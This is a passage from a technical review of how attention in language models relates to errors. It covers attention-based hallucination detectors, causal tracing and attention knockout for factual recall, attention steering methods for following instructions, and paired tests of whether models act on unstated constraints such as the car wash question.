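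The paper tested SinkProbe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of questions and maths problems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.896, and it was the best of the seven methods compared in 23 of the 28 pairs of model and dataset. Many of its leads were small. For Llama 3.2-3B on HaluEvalQA, SinkProbe scored 0.847 and the runner-up 0.846, a gap smaller than the variation of about 0.008 between test splits. The other six methods all used attention too, so the comparison can't show whether SinkProbe beats hidden-state probes or the model's confidence.

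The highest-scoring token was nearly always in the prompt, typically the special token that begins the text. The lower a token ranked, the more likely it was to come from the answer. Most were special tokens, spaces, punctuation or markers of the answer format. SinkProbe can thus predict errors fairly well from attention to mostly surface tokens. This adds to the doubt about whether SAT Probe's success depends on constraint tokens, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same questions.

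Length is again a possible explanation. If a head spread its attention evenly over all the visible tokens, the first token's score would be 0.052 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.016 in a text of 400. A classifier could therefore estimate the length of the text from these scores, and wrong solutions to maths problems may well be longer than right ones. Harder questions could also change the attention pattern and produce more errors, without the pattern causing the errors. A classifier given only the lengths of the prompt and response would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't include one. It describes the scores as a correlational signal and leaves open whether sinks cause errors.

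### An error signal without a location

Suppose we ask for a book that Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939, and the model answers *The Old Man and the Sea*, which is from 1952. RAUQ might assign low confidence at "Old", and SinkProbe might detect unusually high attention to the first token. Either method could correctly flag the answer as wrong without showing that the problem was the date rather than the author.

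We can't work this out from the fact that weights sum to 1, either. Suppose a head's weight on the sink rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The other tokens together must lose 0.20, but the loss could fall on any of them:

| | Before | Dates lose attention | Other words lose attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dates | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Other words | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

SinkProbe's strongest feature might be the same in the last two columns, although the head neglects the dates in only one of them.

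Lookback Lens, an alternative to SinkProbe, gives slightly more information. It compares attention to the prompt with attention to the response so far, and its AUROC in the same tests ranged from 0.741 to 0.879. A low share of attention to the prompt could suggest that the model has drifted from the question as a whole, but it doesn't identify a specific part of the question. SAT Probe gives a separate estimate for each constraint, although a low estimate may reflect only general unreliability.

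### Comparison with hidden-state probes

A probe can also use a model's hidden states. These include what the MLP layers have added, so they might reveal errors better than attention weights do.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested both on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attention measure was entropy, which is low when the weights concentrate on a few tokens and high when they are spread out. Aiersilan measured it at the last token of the answer, averaged it over the heads, and used the best of three layers. The hidden-state probe was a linear classifier on the same token's vector at the best layer. These are the ranges of AUROC across the three models:

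| Dataset | Hidden-state probe | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Synthetic statements | 0.998–1.000 | 0.639–0.774 |

The hidden-state probe detects errors better than averaged attention entropy in every case, but the comparison is uneven because the probe has 3,584 or 4,096 inputs and learns from labelled examples, while entropy is a single number with no training. The result shows that averaged entropy is usually a poor detector, but it doesn't show that attention weights in general contain little information about errors.

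The datasets also supplied the answers, so the false ones were not the models' own mistakes. A probe may do well here by detecting how false answers tend to sound. Methods that compare several generated answers scored close to chance because they did not use the supplied answer. Each dataset had at most 400 items, with a fifth of them used for testing. Choosing the best layer by its AUROC also makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

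Entropy did well only on HaluEval-QA, where the prompt includes a passage with the relevant facts. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the supporting words when the passage backs the answer. But entropy worked best in the first layer, where each vector represents little more than its own token. A head there could respond to an answer that repeats a word from the passage without processing whether the answer is true. Length could also contribute. Attention spread evenly over 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0, compared with 3.7 over 40 tokens, so longer false answers would tend to score higher.

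Vazhentsev and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they trained both kinds of detector on answers that Llama-3.1 8B had generated itself. They tested each detector on the dataset it was trained on, then on a dataset left out of its training. The figures are average PRRs over ten datasets:

| Detector | Main input | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention | 0.538 | 0.220 |
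| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| RAUQ (no training) | Attention and confidence | 0.432 | 0.432 |

Neither kind of input has a clear advantage here. SAPLMA, the method on which Aiersilan modelled the hidden-state probe, does worse than both trained attention detectors. The two studies use different measures and different versions of the model, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the near-perfect AUROCs on supplied answers are a poor guide to how well such a probe catches a model's own errors.

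Every trained detector does much worse on a new dataset, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns specific to its training questions. RAUQ avoids this loss because it needs no training. Attention alone doesn't explain this advantage, because perplexity, which also needs no training and ignores attention, averages 0.385 on the same ten datasets and beats all the trained detectors on new data.

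The names of these methods can mislead. In some papers, an "attention probe" is a classifier that reads hidden states and has an attention mechanism of its own. It learns two vectors, q and v, and combines the hidden states x(i) of all the tokens into one score:

score = Σ softmax(q · x(i)) × (v · x(i)), over all tokens i

The softmax weights here belong to the probe. They indicate which parts of the text the probe drew useful information from, and the model itself may have barely attended to those tokens. A high AUROC for such a probe is evidence that the model's hidden states contain information about errors, but it doesn't show whether the model's attention weights could predict the same errors.

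## Blocking and shifting attention to test its effect

Attention can differ between right and wrong answers without affecting them, so researchers have to change it and run the model again to find out whether it matters. They can block attention to certain tokens and check whether the model still answers correctly, or increase it and check whether the output improves. Blocking experiments show that correct factual answers often depend on attention to the name in the question. Increasing attention has helped models follow written instructions, but extra attention to function words brought no consistent benefit.

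### Causal tracing

Before blocking attention, it helps to know where a model holds the information that attention might carry. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for it with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They run the model three times:

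1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about which landmark the prompt names, so it will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one position. The model then continues from there without further changes.

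Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.40 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.20 in the restored run. The noise lowers the probability by 0.35 (the total effect), and restoring the single vector raises it by 0.15 (the vector's indirect effect). To have this much effect, the vector must contain much of what the model needs to produce the answer.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, the name that the fact is about, had the largest effect at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in late layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, but the effect at the subject, long before the prediction, was a new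 finding.

Restoring only what the MLP layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only what the attention layers had added recovered up to 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the MLP layers at the subject. They restored the vector at the subject's last token in one layer, but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Apparently, an early vector identifies the Space Needle but the MLP layers must still retrieve facts about it, whereas a later vector already contains those facts. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

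Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts at the last token of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing supports the first claim better than the second, because it locates information but doesn't show which route the information takes to the prediction.

### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) directly tested how information about a subject reaches the position where the model predicts the answer. The model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It makes that prediction at "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach that position. Attention knockout sets the attention scores from "by" to the subject's tokens to minus infinity in every head of a layer, so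 the weights on those tokens are exactly zero after the softmax.

Blocking one token also changes the weights on the others. In the four-token example from the first section, a head gave "Jordan" a weight of 0.64:

| Token | Normal weight | Weight with "Jordan" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.64 | 0 |
| born | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| year | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| the | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The head no longer collects anything from "Jordan", but it collects almost three times as much from "born". If the answer changes, the cause could be the missing information or the unusual mixture that replaces it.

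Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once, because information that can't pass in one layer may pass in the next. They blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 layers in GPT-J, and tested about 1,200 facts on each model. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, such as "is owned by", cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The models therefore seem to bring information about the relation to the last position first and information about the subject later.

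Part of the drop in probability came from blocking the first token of the text, whatever word it was. When the researchers left attention to that token intact, blocking the subject cut the probability by up to 40% instead of 60%. The first token is usually an attention sink, which may explain the difference. If a head normally gives the sink 0.8 of its attention and the sink adds almost nothing to the output, blocking the sink makes the head's output about five times as strong. The 40% figure is therefore the better estimate of how much the answer depends on the subject's content.

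The study also examined the steps before and after the transfer. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for the vocabulary, as a model normally does only after its last layer, to see what information the model had gathered there. In late layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Removing the outputs of early MLP layers at that position reduced the proportion of related words by about 88%, whereas removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

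The researchers used the same conversion on what each attention layer adds at the last position. They counted an extraction whenever the highest-scoring token was the answer the model eventually gave. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts. Blocking attention made it much rarer:

| Tokens the last position could attend to | Facts with an extraction |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 68.2% |
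| All except the subject | 30.2% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% |
| Only the last token of the subject and itself | 44.4% |
| Only the first token of the text | 0% |

Attention to the last token of the subject and to the last position itself thus preserves much of the effect. The heads also use information about the relation to select "Apple" from everything the model associates with Beats Music, rather than copying the most prominent association. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when tokens were ordered by their scores under the subject's vector.

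On this account, the model recalls a fact in three steps. MLP layers add related information to the vector at the subject's last token, attention carries the relation to the last position of the prompt, and attention heads in later layers extract the answer from the subject. But MLP outputs at the last position also matched the answer for 31.3% of the facts, and for about a tenth of those, no attention layer had extracted it.

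These findings give a reason to measure attention to the subject's name when a model recalls a fact. But information about both the subject and the relation has to reach the last position, so measuring attention to the name alone misses the relation. The experiments also used only facts that the models recalled correctly, so they show what correct answers depend on but not whether weak attention causes wrong ones.

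### Differences between models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 correctly answered facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers had the same large effect at the last token of the subject. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built from Qwen, early attention layers also had a large effect at that token, often larger than that of the MLP layers.

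But a second test seemed to contradict the first. The researchers restored the vector at the subject while holding the output of one layer to its corrupted value, choosing the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table gives the resulting fall in the restored vector's effect:

| Model | Attention layer held | MLP layer held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
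| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 0% | 84% |

By this test, the MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer through other layers. They therefore set attention's output at the subject's last token to zero across five consecutive layers. In most Qwen models, blocking attention in the early layers substantially reduced the number of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens. Some results didn't fit the division between model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

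Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many facts in their early attention layers. Their results also fit a weaker claim, that these layers combine the tokens of a name. In "Space Needle", the model needs attention to carry information about "Space" to the position of "Needle". Without it, the MLP layers at that position receive only "Needle" and may fail to retrieve the right facts even if they store them. An experiment restricted to one-token names could help separate the two explanations.

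Either way, the difference concerns how the model builds its representation of the subject, and it leaves the later transfer to the last position largely untested. It shows that attention has two roles in recall, one within the name and one between the name and the prediction. SAT Probe measures only the second, because it uses attention from the last position.

### Splitting a head's output by token

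Knockout removes a token's entire contribution. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) instead measures each token's contribution through each attention head in an unmodified model. This contribution is the token's value vector weighted by attention, and summing the contributions over all tokens gives the head's whole output.

The researchers trained linear probes to recognise which of five relations a sentence expressed, such as one person being the child of another. The probes had five examples of each relation and used contributions at the position just before the second name in the sentence, where the model has to recall that name. These are the ranges of accuracy across three Llama models and one Qwen model, where guessing would give 20%:

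| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of each head, all tokens included | 89.7–91.1% |
| Contribution of the subject's last token, separately for each head | 64.6–65.3% |
| Contribution of the subject's last token, added up over heads | 59.6–60.2% |

The subject's last token contributes some information about the relation, but the rest of the sentence contributes much more. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the relation reaches the last position largely from other tokens. Accuracy also falls when the contributions are summed over heads, as expected if different heads carry different information.

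A probe on the whole output has an advantage because that output already includes the subject's contribution. Popovič and Färber can trace a probe's decision back to individual tokens by multiplying each token's contribution by the probe's coefficients. They stress that this explains the probe's decision, not the language model's. In causal work, the method can help researchers choose what to block. They could knock out the few combinations of head and token that carry most of the signal and see whether the model still recalls the name.

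### Three heads that track sentence length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, give one of the clearest examples of attention measurements and interventions pointing to the same mechanism. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length, with prompts such as:

> Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word "telescope".

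When the target length is ten words or fewer, almost all of the model's sentences have exactly the right length, and even at 24 words the median error is less than four words. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many words remain.

The researchers first used activation patching to find where the model stores the requested length. Suppose one prompt asks for a six-word sentence ending in "telescope" and another asks for a ten-word sentence ending in the same word, and the model begins both sentences with the same five words. "Telescope" should come next under the first prompt but not under the second. The researchers ran the model on the second prompt and replaced the vector at one token with the corresponding vector from the first. If "telescope" became much more likely, the copied vector must have carried the length.

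The experiment tested two tokens, the number and the "-word" that follows it. From about layer 4, copying the vector at "-word" was enough to make the model end the sentence early. After layer 18, the effect almost disappeared. The requested length therefore moves from the number to "-word" in the first few layers, and later tokens get it from there by layer 18.

The researchers therefore searched layer 18 for the heads that read the requested length. For every head in that layer, they measured the magnitude of the vector that "-word" contributed to each token of the sentence. Only three heads stood out. One responded most strongly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third right at the end. In both short and long sentences, their combined contribution rose smoothly and was largest just before the sentence reached the requested length.

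The queries and keys help explain the pattern. In a related task, the key at the end of a string contained the target length, and the query contained the current position. For two of the heads, the query and key matched best when the position was about equal to the target length. These heads therefore attend most strongly to the length when the model is about to reach it.

The related task involved a condition that was not written in any token of the prompt. The researchers showed the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third should end. The model stored the length at the punctuation that closed each string. When the researchers replaced the vectors there with vectors from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. They also searched for other text that strongly activated the same heads and found tweets,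 haikus and table cells.

The study avoids two problems described earlier. The researchers measured contributions instead of raw weights, so an attention sink with a large weight and a short value vector wouldn't have stood out. They also chose the layer by patching before they looked for heads. This left 64 candidates instead of the model's 5,120, so finding three heads with a sensible pattern is less likely to be a coincidence.

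The example also shows how measuring attention to constraint tokens could mislead. A researcher who marked only "10" as the constraint would find little attention to it in layer 18, because the information about length has moved to "-word". In the task with strings, that information is held at the closing punctuation, which most definitions would class as a surface token.

Patching shows that the vector at "-word" matters up to layer 18, and the contributions show which heads read from it there. But no experiment switched off the three heads, so it isn't clear that the model needs them. Blocking those heads from attending to "-word" would test this directly. Comparing sentences of the right and wrong length could also show whether the heads' attention to "-word" weakens when the model gets the length wrong.

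### Increasing attention to function words

Shifting attention instead tests whether a model makes errors because it gives some tokens too little weight. If that is the cause, giving those tokens more weight should help.

Dangal and Shakya increased attention to function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these tokens help a model carry context across a sentence by passing information from one to the next. They added a fixed number to each function token's attention score before the softmax, in every head of every layer. The largest number they used was 2, which multiplies a token's weight by 7.39 relative to tokens whose scores were unchanged. At that setting, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

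Dangal and Shakya did not find the benefit they expected. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, by up to 5 percentage points, but they ran that test with only two random seeds. In OPT-1.3B, small gains over short distances and small losses over longer ones almost cancelled out. They take these results as support for their view that function tokens matter because of the context their vectors hold.

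Two details weaken this evidence. Dangal and Shakya verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they report effects up to a distance of 90. The increase was also surprisingly small, from 16% to 24%, when a head that gave function tokens 20% of its attention should give them 65% after the change. This suggests either that most of the attention to function tokens came from heads that already focused on them, or that the bonus had less effect than intended.

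The outcome measure is also a problem. Dangal and Shakya report changes in "degradation", which they define elsewhere in the paper as the fall in attention with distance. If they mean the same thing here, the experiment shows that a bonus for function tokens doesn't stop attention from fading, but it doesn't directly show how the bonus affects the model's predictions.

Dangal and Shakya also compared how well unmodified models, without the bonus, could retrieve one of four invented facts. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the three distractors in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Attention had faded less in OPT (82%) than in LLaMA (90%), so the model that kept more of its attention also retrieved more. Dangal and Shakya regard the result as the opposite of what the fading would predict, but it isn't evidence against a relationship between fading and retrieval,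 though two models are too few to establish whether there is one.

### Increasing attention to instructions

Methods that increase attention to written instructions have been more successful. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first for large language models, PASTA, which lets a user highlight part of a prompt. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of tokens outside the highlighted part by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

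To select the heads, the researchers changed one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on all the tasks. For LLaMA-7B, changing 50 to 100 of its 1,024 heads gave the best results, and changing every head worked worse.

With the instruction highlighted, the share of LLaMA-7B's responses in valid JSON rose from 60.0% to 96.6%. On an instruction to replace "he" and "she" with "they", success rose from 71.8% to 96.4%. The higher figures are for heads chosen partly with examples of the same task. With heads chosen only on other tasks, the method reached 88.2% on the JSON task and 83.7% on the pronoun task.

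The JSON task also asked for a person's occupation, and responses that followed the format didn't always give the right one. In GPT-J, the share of responses in valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also gave the correct occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. The model attended more to the instruction and may have attended too little to the biography that contained the answer.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, changed all heads but limited the push. Their method, Spotlight, checks how much attention a head gives the instructions at each position. If the share is below a target, usually 10%, it adds

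log(target share / current share)

to the score of each instruction token. A head that already exceeds the target stays as it is.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) used a still simpler rule, adding the same number to the attention scores of the instruction tokens in all heads and layers, however much attention those tokens already receive. This multiplies the tokens' attention weights, relative to those of other tokens, by a factor between 1 and 20 that the researchers choose for each task.

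The three rules can have very different effects on the same head. The table shows one head that gives the instruction 2% of its attention and another that gives it 30%:

| Method | Starting at 2% | Starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, if it selects the head | 67% | 98% |
| Spotlight, target 10% | 9% | 30% |
| Attention boosting, factor 10 | 17% | 81% |

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested Spotlight on IFEval, the benchmark of instructions that a program can check. These are the percentages of prompts on which a model followed every instruction:

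| Model | Unmodified | PASTA | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 32% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 44% | 51% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41% | 42% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 45% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49% | 52% | 55% |

Spotlight improved every model, by about 8 percentage points on average. But the scores without Spotlight are low, given that Li, Yu and colleagues recorded 75.2% for the slightly older Llama-3-8B on the same benchmark. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, which may have made the instructions harder to follow. If so, part of the gain could come from Spotlight offsetting the effect of the rewriting.

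The Spotlight experiments also included five-turn conversations, in which each reply pushes the instructions further back. Accuracy fell by 18.2% on average in the unmodified models and by 9.3% with Spotlight. Repeating the instructions at every turn also helped, and it requires no access to the model's internals. In the reported comparison, accuracy fell by about 5% with repetition and by 20% when the instructions appeared once.

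Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tasks included answering in a given emotional tone, answering as if seeking power or wealth, and giving factually correct answers:

| Instruction | Unmodified | PASTA | Spotlight | Attention boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adopt a persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
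| Answer correctly | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |

All three methods made the model much more likely to express the emotion. The differences on the persona are less certain, because the margins of error are 3 to 6 points. None of the methods improved factual accuracy. Attending more to an instruction to answer correctly doesn't give the model facts it lacks.

### Why the results differ

Dangal and Shakya's bonus for function words is the same operation as attention boosting. Both add a constant to the scores of chosen tokens in every head and layer. The bonus, with its factor of 7.39, is well within the range that Guardieiro and colleagues used, so its size alone can't explain why only one of the interventions helped.

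The choice of tokens is a more likely explanation. "Respond as if you are feeling sad" sets a condition that the response has to meet, so a model that neglects it will probably fail, whereas a comma usually sets no such condition. The models also differ, since Guardieiro and colleagues used one trained to follow instructions, while Dangal and Shakya used base models, which lack that training. Increasing attention to commas and to an instruction in the same model, on the same task, would show how much of the difference comes from the tokens.

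Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they changed all heads, yet Spotlight changes all heads and did better than PASTA on IFEval. The difference may come from how much attention each method moves. PASTA moves nearly all of a head's attention to the highlighted text, so applying it to every head would leave little attention for the rest of the prompt. Spotlight leaves about 90% of the attention for other tokens in the heads it changes, so it can change every head without this problem.

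Changing too few heads can also be a problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing a single head in one layer, or all the heads in one layer, often made the model worse at following instructions. Changing one head position in every layer usually helped, and changing all heads in every layer helped most. Venkateswaran and Contractor infer that many layers use information about the instructions. A sudden change in one layer may also give the next layer an input it can't use well.

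Increasing attention to an instruction stops helping when too little is left for the rest of the prompt. Spotlight produced incoherent output when its attention target was extreme. With a target of 20%, a model instructed to sound sad answered the question "How do you define art?" and sounded sad, but at 40% it ignored the question and only described its sadness.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain this trade-off with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt each supply rules, and attention determines how strongly each rule affects the next step. Suppose m rules from the instruction and k other rules apply. If boosting multiplies the weight of the instruction's rules by M, the other rules need to be stronger by a factor of

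(m × M + k) / (m + k)

to override the instruction. With M = 10, this factor is 5.5 if both sides have five rules, but only 1.09 if one instruction rule competes with 99 others. Boosting should therefore help less in long, complicated prompts. The same boost also weakens the rules that the model needs to answer the question, and if it is large enough, they stop having any effect.

An attention head's output is a weighted average of its value vectors, so changing the attention weights can't produce a vector outside the range those values span. Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that this is why attention methods damage fluency less than methods that add new vectors to the model's hidden states. This safeguard is only partial, because a mixture within that range can still be one that later layers never received in training.

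### A necessary route and a sufficient push

If blocking attention to a name stops a model from answering correctly, the model needed that attention under those conditions. This doesn't show that increasing the same attention would correct a wrong answer.

Suppose a head has to copy a player's year of birth from the name to the last position. For a famous player, the MLP layers have already added the year to the vector at the end of the name. If the head gives the name an attention weight of 0.02, it may copy too little of the year to affect the answer, and raising the weight to 0.20 could help. For an obscure player, the MLP layers have retrieved nothing, so raising the weight copies ten times as much of a vector that doesn't contain the year. The head's route from the name to the last position is necessary for both players, but extra attention can correct only the error for the famous player.

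Boosting attention is well suited to written instructions because everything the model needs is in the prompt. If the model uses commas despite the instruction, the words "no commas" are still there to attend to. But when a fact is stored in the model's weights, the name in the question only helps the model retrieve it.

A route can matter even if boosting attention to its token has no effect, because the head may already take enough from that token. For example, a player's name with a weight of 0.9 can hardly gain any more. A large weight doesn't show that a route matters, either. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) reports a similar gap between weight and effect in a model that learns weights over its own earlier layers instead of over tokens. One source received about 9% of the weight, but removing it had no detectable effect.

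If blocking attention leaves the output unchanged, that attention may still normally contribute to it, because the same information may reach the output by another route, as in the 2019 classifiers. Blocking attention in several layers at once, as Geva and colleagues did, closes some of those routes but disturbs the model more.

An experiment still missing for factual answers would increase attention to the name in questions the model gets wrong. It would need to separate facts the model can recall when the question is reworded from facts it hasn't learned. If extra attention corrected only the first kind of error, weak attention would be a cause of some factual errors. As a control, the experiment could add the same amount of attention to surface tokens, such as "Tell me", which should correct neither kind of error.

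## Constraints a model encodes but does not act on

The car wash question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, a constraint the question leaves unstated. The question spread online in February 2026, and Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* tested each model once with a forced choice. Forty-two models said to walk. The 11 that said to drive included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a much weaker model. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, only five models were right every time when Opper repeated the question.

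A model that answers "walk" may have failed to encode the constraint, or it may have encoded the constraint but still based its answer on the distance. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by studying models' behaviour, replacing parts of the question (occlusion), training probes and patching activations. None of these studies measures attention weights, so they bear on attention only indirectly, by testing whether a model that encodes a constraint also follows it.

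### How the answer changes with distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested seven open-weight models. For each prompt they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A score of 0 means the answers are equally likely, +2.3 means "walk" is ten times as likely, and a negative score means driving is the more likely answer. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

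With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in all six. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need to have the car at the car wash determined the answer, the car wash score should stay below zero, which favours driving, and barely change with distance.

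| Model | Car wash score at 10 m | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Car wash: first distance favouring driving | Coffee shop: first distance favouring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | −10.1 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | −4.9 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | −7.1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | −2.9 | 2 km | 5 km |
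| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | −2.4 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | −2.0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | −2.5 | 10 m | 500 m |

In every model, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee shop score did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The constraint shifted the curve towards driving but did not flatten it. In six models, the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. Questions about a gas station and a tire shop gave similar curves.

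GPT-OSS-120B answers correctly because it barely prefers walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. The constraint moves its score by 2.5 on average, slightly less than the 2.9 in Qwen3-32B, which answers incorrectly. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that only GPT-OSS-120B had taken the car into account.

A correlation can't establish that the shift is roughly constant, as Li, Zhang and colleagues describe it, because two curves can correlate perfectly even when one is half as steep as the other. At 10 metres the shift in Qwen3-8B was 8.8, well above its average of 4.9. The constraint may therefore weaken the effect of distance as well as shift the model towards driving. Some of that shift may come from word association, since the car wash prompts mention a car and the coffee shop prompts are about coffee.

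A model's scores can vary with a cue even when its final choice stays correct. In another test, a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed. The scores again depended on the price, but five of six models chose the right shop at every price from $0 to $500.

### Replacing the goal or the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues also replaced either the goal ("get my car washed") or the distance and measured how far the score moved. They then divided the average effect of replacing the distance by that of replacing the goal. The result depended heavily on the replacement text:

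| Replacement for the goal | Replacement for the distance | Ratio in the six models that said "walk" | Ratio in GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" | 8.7 to 38 | 4.2 |
| "take care of something" | "not far from my home" | 1.2 to 19 | 0.5 |

A hundred kilometres is an extreme change from 100 metres, while "not far" still implies a short trip, so distance matters more in the first row. The prompt also still mentions a "carwashing store" after the goal has changed, and a model might infer that a car is involved. If so, replacing only the goal phrase would understate the constraint's effect, because other words also convey the constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat the ratios as a rough ranking and base their conclusions on the distance curves.

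### Selectivity

A model that always recommends driving gets the car wash question right without considering the car. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues paired each scenario with a version in which the constraint no longer applies. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, they can walk. The researchers define selectivity as

S = p(present) − p(absent)

Here p(present) is the probability that the model outputs the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and p(absent) is the probability that it outputs the same action when the constraint does not apply. A model that always outputs "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always outputs "walk" also has a selectivity of 0. A model that outputs "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card has a selectivity of 1.

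Averaging accuracy over both versions gives (1 + S) / 2. Accuracy on the constraint-present version alone is higher than this average by

½ × (rate of applying an absent constraint − rate of missing a present one)

A test without constraint-absent versions therefore flatters any model that errs mainly on the side of caution.

All ten models in the paired test erred that way. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave them 100 scenarios in July 2026, as a choice between two actions, and sampled each version seven times. These are six of the ten, with the people who had rated the scenarios:

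| Model | p(present) | p(absent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

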